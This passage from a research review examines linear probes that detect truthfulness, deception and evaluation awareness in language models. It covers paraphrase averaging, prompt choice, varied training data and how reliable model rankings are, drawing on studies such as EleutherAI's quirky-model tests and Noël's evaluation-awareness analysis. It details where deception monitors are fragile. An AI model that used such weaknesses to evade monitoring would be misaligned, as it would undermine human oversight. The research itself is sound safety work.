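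### Results on the "quirky" models

EleutherAI tested the method on the models that Mallen and colleagues trained to answer incorrectly in Bob's prompts. It trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. With standardised templates and averaging over all layers, the method's best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648. A mass-mean probe, which is VINC-S with only the supervision term, reached 0.63. PCA on contrast pairs, which weights variance and negative covariance equally, reached 0.611.

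The best settings all included the variance term and left out negative covariance, which hurt performance when the researchers averaged over all layers. At the earliest informative layer, almost all settings with the variance term worked about equally well. The researchers concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and that their experiments were largely unsuccessful.

EleutherAI reports no direct comparison with CCS or logistic regression. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with PCA on their ten ordinary datasets, where CCS was 1.1 points more accurate on average. That gap is small and comes from a different task, so we can't infer from it how CCS would compare with VINC-S. Mallen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 for their best supervised probe, but this isn't comparable with 0.648 either, because they chose one informative layer instead of averaging over all layers.

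EleutherAI also points out a weakness in the test. The probes read the answer token, but the fine-tuning had trained the models to produce an answer after the prompt's last token, so the activations came from texts unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The software is still available. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a package that includes CCS, logistic regression and VINC, the unsupervised version.

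### Penalising differences or averaging over them

Training a probe with a penalty on differences between paraphrases requires $k$ runs per training statement, but only one run for each new statement after that. Averaging scores takes $k$ runs for every new statement and leaves the probe's direction unchanged. The penalty is therefore attractive for a monitor that has to check a lot of text, provided that the penalty doesn't remove useful information along with the effect of wording.

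It can do that if truth and wording affect the same directions. Suppose true statements lie around (1, 1) and false ones around (−1, −1). Each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 1, which stays the same across paraphrases. The wording adds separate noise of the same size to the second coordinate only.

| Method | Direction | Runs per statement | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | (1, 1) | 1 | 87.6 |
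| Moderate penalty | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 89.0 |
| Very strong penalty | (1, 0) | 1 | 84.1 |
| Average over nine prompts | (1, 1) | 9 | 91.6 |

The very strong penalty makes the score independent of wording, but it discards the second coordinate's evidence about truth and does worse than no correction. A moderate penalty helps a little. Averaging does best here because it reduces the noise from wording and keeps both coordinates.

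A penalty also depends on the paraphrases in the training data. With 100 propositions and their negations in three paraphrases each, the differences between paraphrases span at most 400 of 4,096 dimensions. A probe that uses only the remaining dimensions would be perfectly invariant in training, but its score could change when a new wording moves the activations along one of them. An unfamiliar wording affects an average less, because it contributes only one of the $k$ scores.

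The two methods can be combined, but each removes some of the variation that the other would remove. EleutherAI averaged over paraphrases when testing all of its probes, including those trained without the invariance penalty. It also used LEACE to erase linear information about which paraphrase a text came from. Together these steps removed much of the variation that the penalty targets before the probes were compared, which may be why the penalty made so little difference. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much the penalty would help a probe that reads only one prompt.

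## Whether averaging over prompts helps in practice

Farquhar and colleagues ran the most direct test on truth. To check their choice of one template per dataset, they also ran three models on three datasets with several templates, as Burns and colleagues had done. Several templates did slightly better on BoolQ in Chinchilla and T5-11B. One template did slightly better on film reviews in Chinchilla and on DBpedia in T5-11B. They found no major effect overall, and the other five comparisons were roughly equal.

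They combined templates by training on them jointly, which doesn't cancel the error in an individual score, so the result is only weak evidence about averaging scores. If they also tested each probe on its own training templates, as Burns and colleagues did, the single-template probe had an easier task because it only had to work under one wording. Equal accuracy would then mean that one direction can work for several templates with little loss of accuracy. It wouldn't show how well a single-template probe works under a new wording.

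People combine prompts to get a more accurate probe, a probe whose results change less with the wording, or a fair comparison between models. Achieving one of these goals doesn't guarantee the others. For example, when every template contains the same misleading feature, averaging can make scores steadier but less accurate.

### Averaging over versions of a physics problem

Direct tests of score averaging on truth probes are hard to find. EleutherAI averaged over paraphrases for all of its probes, so it had no single-prompt result for comparison. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compare one prompt with several, but their probe predicts something other than truth. They wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems. The versions differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy, and a computer algebra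 program confirmed that the answer stays the same.

They call a problem "sensitive" if changing the detail lowers the probability of the correct answer by at least 39% (a drop of 0.5 in log-probability). Half of the 140 problems they labelled were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their probe predicts this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. They averaged these activations over the four versions and tested logistic regression on 135 problems, holding out one problem at a time.

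The averaged probe, which takes four runs of the model, had an AUROC of 0.760 (95% interval 0.675 to 0.838). A separately tuned probe that used one version at a time, and so took one run, reached 0.747. The difference of 0.013 is small compared with the width of that interval. An interval for the difference itself would probably be narrower, because both probes were evaluated on the same problems, but the paper doesn't report one. The probes also used different layers (18 and 16), each the best of a sweep.

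If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, AUROC depends only on the gap between the class averages divided by the standard deviation. The rise from 0.747 to 0.760 then corresponds to a standard deviation about 6% smaller. By the variance formula from the previous section, averaging four prompts would produce that reduction if their errors had a correlation of about 0.85. At that correlation, averaging even an unlimited number of prompts would raise AUROC only to about 0.765. A correlation that high is plausible here because the prompts usually share every word except one number. Paraphrases that differ more might have less correlated errors.

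In a separate test on a smaller set of problems, averaging two versions gave 0.735 and averaging four gave 0.731. The appendix lists a figure close to the second, 0.7308, for a probe on that set that uses the variation in hidden states between versions, so this test may not have evaluated averaging.

The result is also hard to apply to truth because of how the label is defined. A problem counts as sensitive based on the model's behavior across all four versions, and the largest drops occur when the irrelevant number nearly equals the answer, which may happen in only one version. An average over all four includes that version, while a probe applied to a different version gets no information about that number. Averaging could therefore have helped by adding information about the label rather than by cancelling noise. A truth probe would not get this benefit, because whether Paris is in France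 doesn't depend on the template.

Averaging takes extra runs, so it should also be compared with methods that need less computation. A classifier that used only the uncertainty of the model's next-word prediction had an AUROC of 0.727 from a single run. The averaged probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so Mishra and colleagues could not distinguish the two.

### Choosing one prompt instead

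Some researchers try several prompts and keep the best one, which takes more computation during development but only one run per statement afterwards. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe that reads the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about its last message. The researchers trained it with three wordings of the question, which asked whether the model had lied, had been honest or had given a truthful answer. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive answers) was 0.82 for the first wording and 0.79 for the other two. They kept the first, although the others did better in some models, including Qwen 3.5 4B.

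The best prompt can also change with the model. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), the researchers trained truthfulness probes for Chinese models, trying ten pairs of honest and deceptive instructions at every layer. They chose the eighth pair for Qwen3 32B and the third for Qwen3 VL 8B. Chance may explain part of that difference, because they were choosing among ten pairs and dozens of layers.

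*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested deception probes on ten datasets and found that choosing a better prompt helped much more on some than on others. On a dataset where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, the AUROC was 0.984 with the default instructions and 0.985 with the best-matched ones. On another, where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. A probe with an AUROC of 0.374 ranks an honest answer as more deceptive than a dishonest one more often than not, so averaging its scores with those of the better probe would probably do worse than using the better probe alone. The researchers suggest that combining several specialised probes may work better than looking for a universal one, but this would require some way to give less weight to the probes that don't fit the case.

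### Varied training data

The clearest gains in accuracy have come from training on many kinds of material. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and trained probes on 41 of them. They tested the probes on the other eight, which involved completing sentences, answering questions from memory and summarising texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last column is for the model's own answers when prompted to judge whether a response is correct.

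| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 77.1 | 63.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54.4 | 50.7 | 63.3 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | The same eight | 69.2 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| The 41, plus other datasets from the same task | The same eight | 71.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| All of these, plus examples from the test dataset | The same eight | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.7 |

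A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was close to chance on other datasets, and training on the 41 datasets raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more tasks. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less, since probes trained on 10 examples from each dataset, about 410 in all, did about as well as probes trained on 800 from each.

These gains are far larger than the 0.013 in the physics study, but more than the wording changed. Each dataset had its own template, and the datasets also differed in subject, task and how the researchers produced wrong answers, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from wording. The baseline was also very low. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple factual statements in newer models often transfer better, so the same variety might improve them less.

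The probes' advantage over asking the model also varied between models. In Mistral-7B, the mass-mean probe reached 77.1%, compared with 64.3% for the better of two methods based on the model's output. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the figures were 73.9% and 72.7%.

More variety doesn't help if it leaves a misleading correlation in place. Von Klinski and colleagues tested which parts of their training method made their probe robust. Reading the token that ends the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised AUROC from 0.607 to 0.898 when a true and a false answer followed the same character's prompt. On the compliance test, where only the false answer follows the requested format, AUROC was still only 0.164. The probe became robust on both tests when they added questions that require the wrong answer. Leaving out one of the three subjects in the training data made almost no difference.

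Averaging over ordinary templates may not separate truth from compliance, because the true answer in those templates is usually also the compliant one. Jayabahu recommends fitting truth probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts when labelled deceptive examples are available. A few prompts chosen to break a known correlation may therefore help more than many paraphrases of one question.

### Steadier results across wordings

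If a researcher always averages over the same nine templates, each statement has only one average, so its spread across templates is zero by construction. A useful test would check whether nine other templates give the same result. Noël's single-author preprint, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), has data that can be used to estimate this, but for probes of evaluation awareness (whether a model detects that it is being tested) rather than truth.

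To build such a probe, researchers describe a test in one set of prompts and ordinary use in another, then subtract one set's average activations from the other's to get a direction. Noël wrote six descriptions of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and placed the same task text in all of them. Two directions built from the same pair but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A direction built from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set, so in this design the wording of the descriptions mattered far more than the number of tasks.

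Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all pairs, 39.9% to the description of the test and 31.5% to the description of ordinary use. For two pairs that share neither description, this implies a cosine of about $c=0.27$. (The published average is higher because some pairs share one description.) Suppose that each direction consists of the common part and an independent part due to its wording. If two researchers each average the directions from $k$ pairs, with no descriptions in common, the expected cosine between their averages is roughly

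$$\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}$$

This gives 0.53 for three pairs and 0.77 for nine. Averaging directions should therefore make the result much more reproducible, but both averages would move towards whatever the prompts have in common, which may not be the intended feature.

The prompts also need to differ in the errors they cause. A study of model outputs, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), compares a vote over 12 different proof-checking prompts with a vote over 12 repetitions of the best one. The varied prompts gave higher balanced accuracy and more consistent verdicts, even though the researchers chose the voting threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results. A single prompt that merged all 12 did about as well as the basic prompt.

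Repeating the same prompt can help a little with written verdicts because a model may sample a different answer each time. It would not help a probe, since the same prompt produces essentially the same activation. Close paraphrases may not help much either. The four questions that Poulis and colleagues used gave closely aligned directions, so their probe scores may share most of their errors. Adding the statement without a question to the average would be more promising. But the questions sometimes made truth readable only at later layers or lowered the peak AUROC, so a single layer may not suit both formats.

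### Comparing models fairly

Researchers also use probe scores to compare models, for example to ask whether larger models are more aware of tests. Noël cites two studies that found opposite trends, by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026). Their score is the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer,

$$\max_{\ell}\,|\mathrm{AUROC}_{\ell}-0.5|$$

Noël calculated the score for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 400 prompts labelled as tests or ordinary use. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the pair of descriptions, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The table shows three pairs that share the same description of a test.

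| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| Service that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A correlation over four models can easily be noise. However, when Noël split the 400 scoring prompts in half, the trends for the 36 pairs correlated at 0.78 between the halves, so the choice of scoring prompts doesn't explain most of the differences between pairs. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in two other model series, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

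The reliability of a ranking depends on how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between models. For $k$ prompt pairs and $n$ blocks of test items, Noël's formula amounts to

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+V_{\text{error}}},\qquad V_{\text{error}}=\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{k}+\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models' overall averages. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the differences between models change from one prompt pair to another, $V_{\text{item}}$ measures the same for blocks of test items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining error. A reliability of 1 means that another sample of prompts and items would give the same ranking, and 0.80 is a common minimum. With one prompt pair and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018.

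If we set $V_{\text{model}}$ to 1, the published figures imply that $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is about 46 and $V_{\text{item}}$ about 3.4. Adding test items reduces only the item and residual terms, so with one prompt pair the reliability can't exceed $1/47\approx0.021$. Adding prompt pairs reduces the prompt term but not the item term, which is $3.4/4=0.85$ with the four blocks of items that Noël used. The reliability therefore levels off at $1/1.85\approx0.54$. Reaching 0.80 would require the error terms to total at most 0.25, but the item term alone is 0.85.

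The ceiling of 0.54 therefore applies to a fixed number of items. By the same formula, four times as many items would raise it to about 0.82. Adding items is almost useless with a single prompt pair but becomes important when a study averages over many pairs.

Noël also estimates that averaging over about nine pairs would give a reliability of 0.80 if models differ as much as published scores imply. Published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102, but the models' averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. The larger range probably includes some of the variation that averaging should remove, since each published score comes from one choice of wording. With the variance Noël measured, the formula gives a reliability below 0.15 for nine pairs. A calculation that treats the two kinds of description separately requires 56 descriptions of a test.

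The number of prompts needed also depends on the models. With the variances measured in OLMo-2, the formula gives ten pairs for a reliability of 0.80. Across the three series, the reliability of a single pair ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. Each series contains only four to six models, too few to estimate these variances precisely. The estimate of nine therefore suggests that one prompt is too few, but it is not precise enough to use as a recommended number.

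Averaging over more prompts could reliably reproduce a ranking that has little to do with evaluation awareness. A classifier that saw only which words occurred in the 400 scoring prompts separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël randomly swapped the labels in Manek's data and built directions from the result, which reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

The variances may be smaller for truth probes. In Noël's design, the two classes have different prompts, so the wording directly affects the difference between their averages. A truth probe usually puts true and false statements in the same template, so anything the template adds equally to both cancels out in the difference. The template's wording can then change the direction only by changing how the model represents truth. Deception probes that contrast an honest instruction with a dishonest one are closer to Noël's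 design.

Models can respond differently to the same change of wording. In *Did you lie?*, the median difference between the three follow-up questions was only 0.03, but the best question varied from model to model. Comparing models on only one question could therefore favour some over others. Averaging each model's accuracy over all three questions would reduce that bias, but it would not make any of the probes more accurate.
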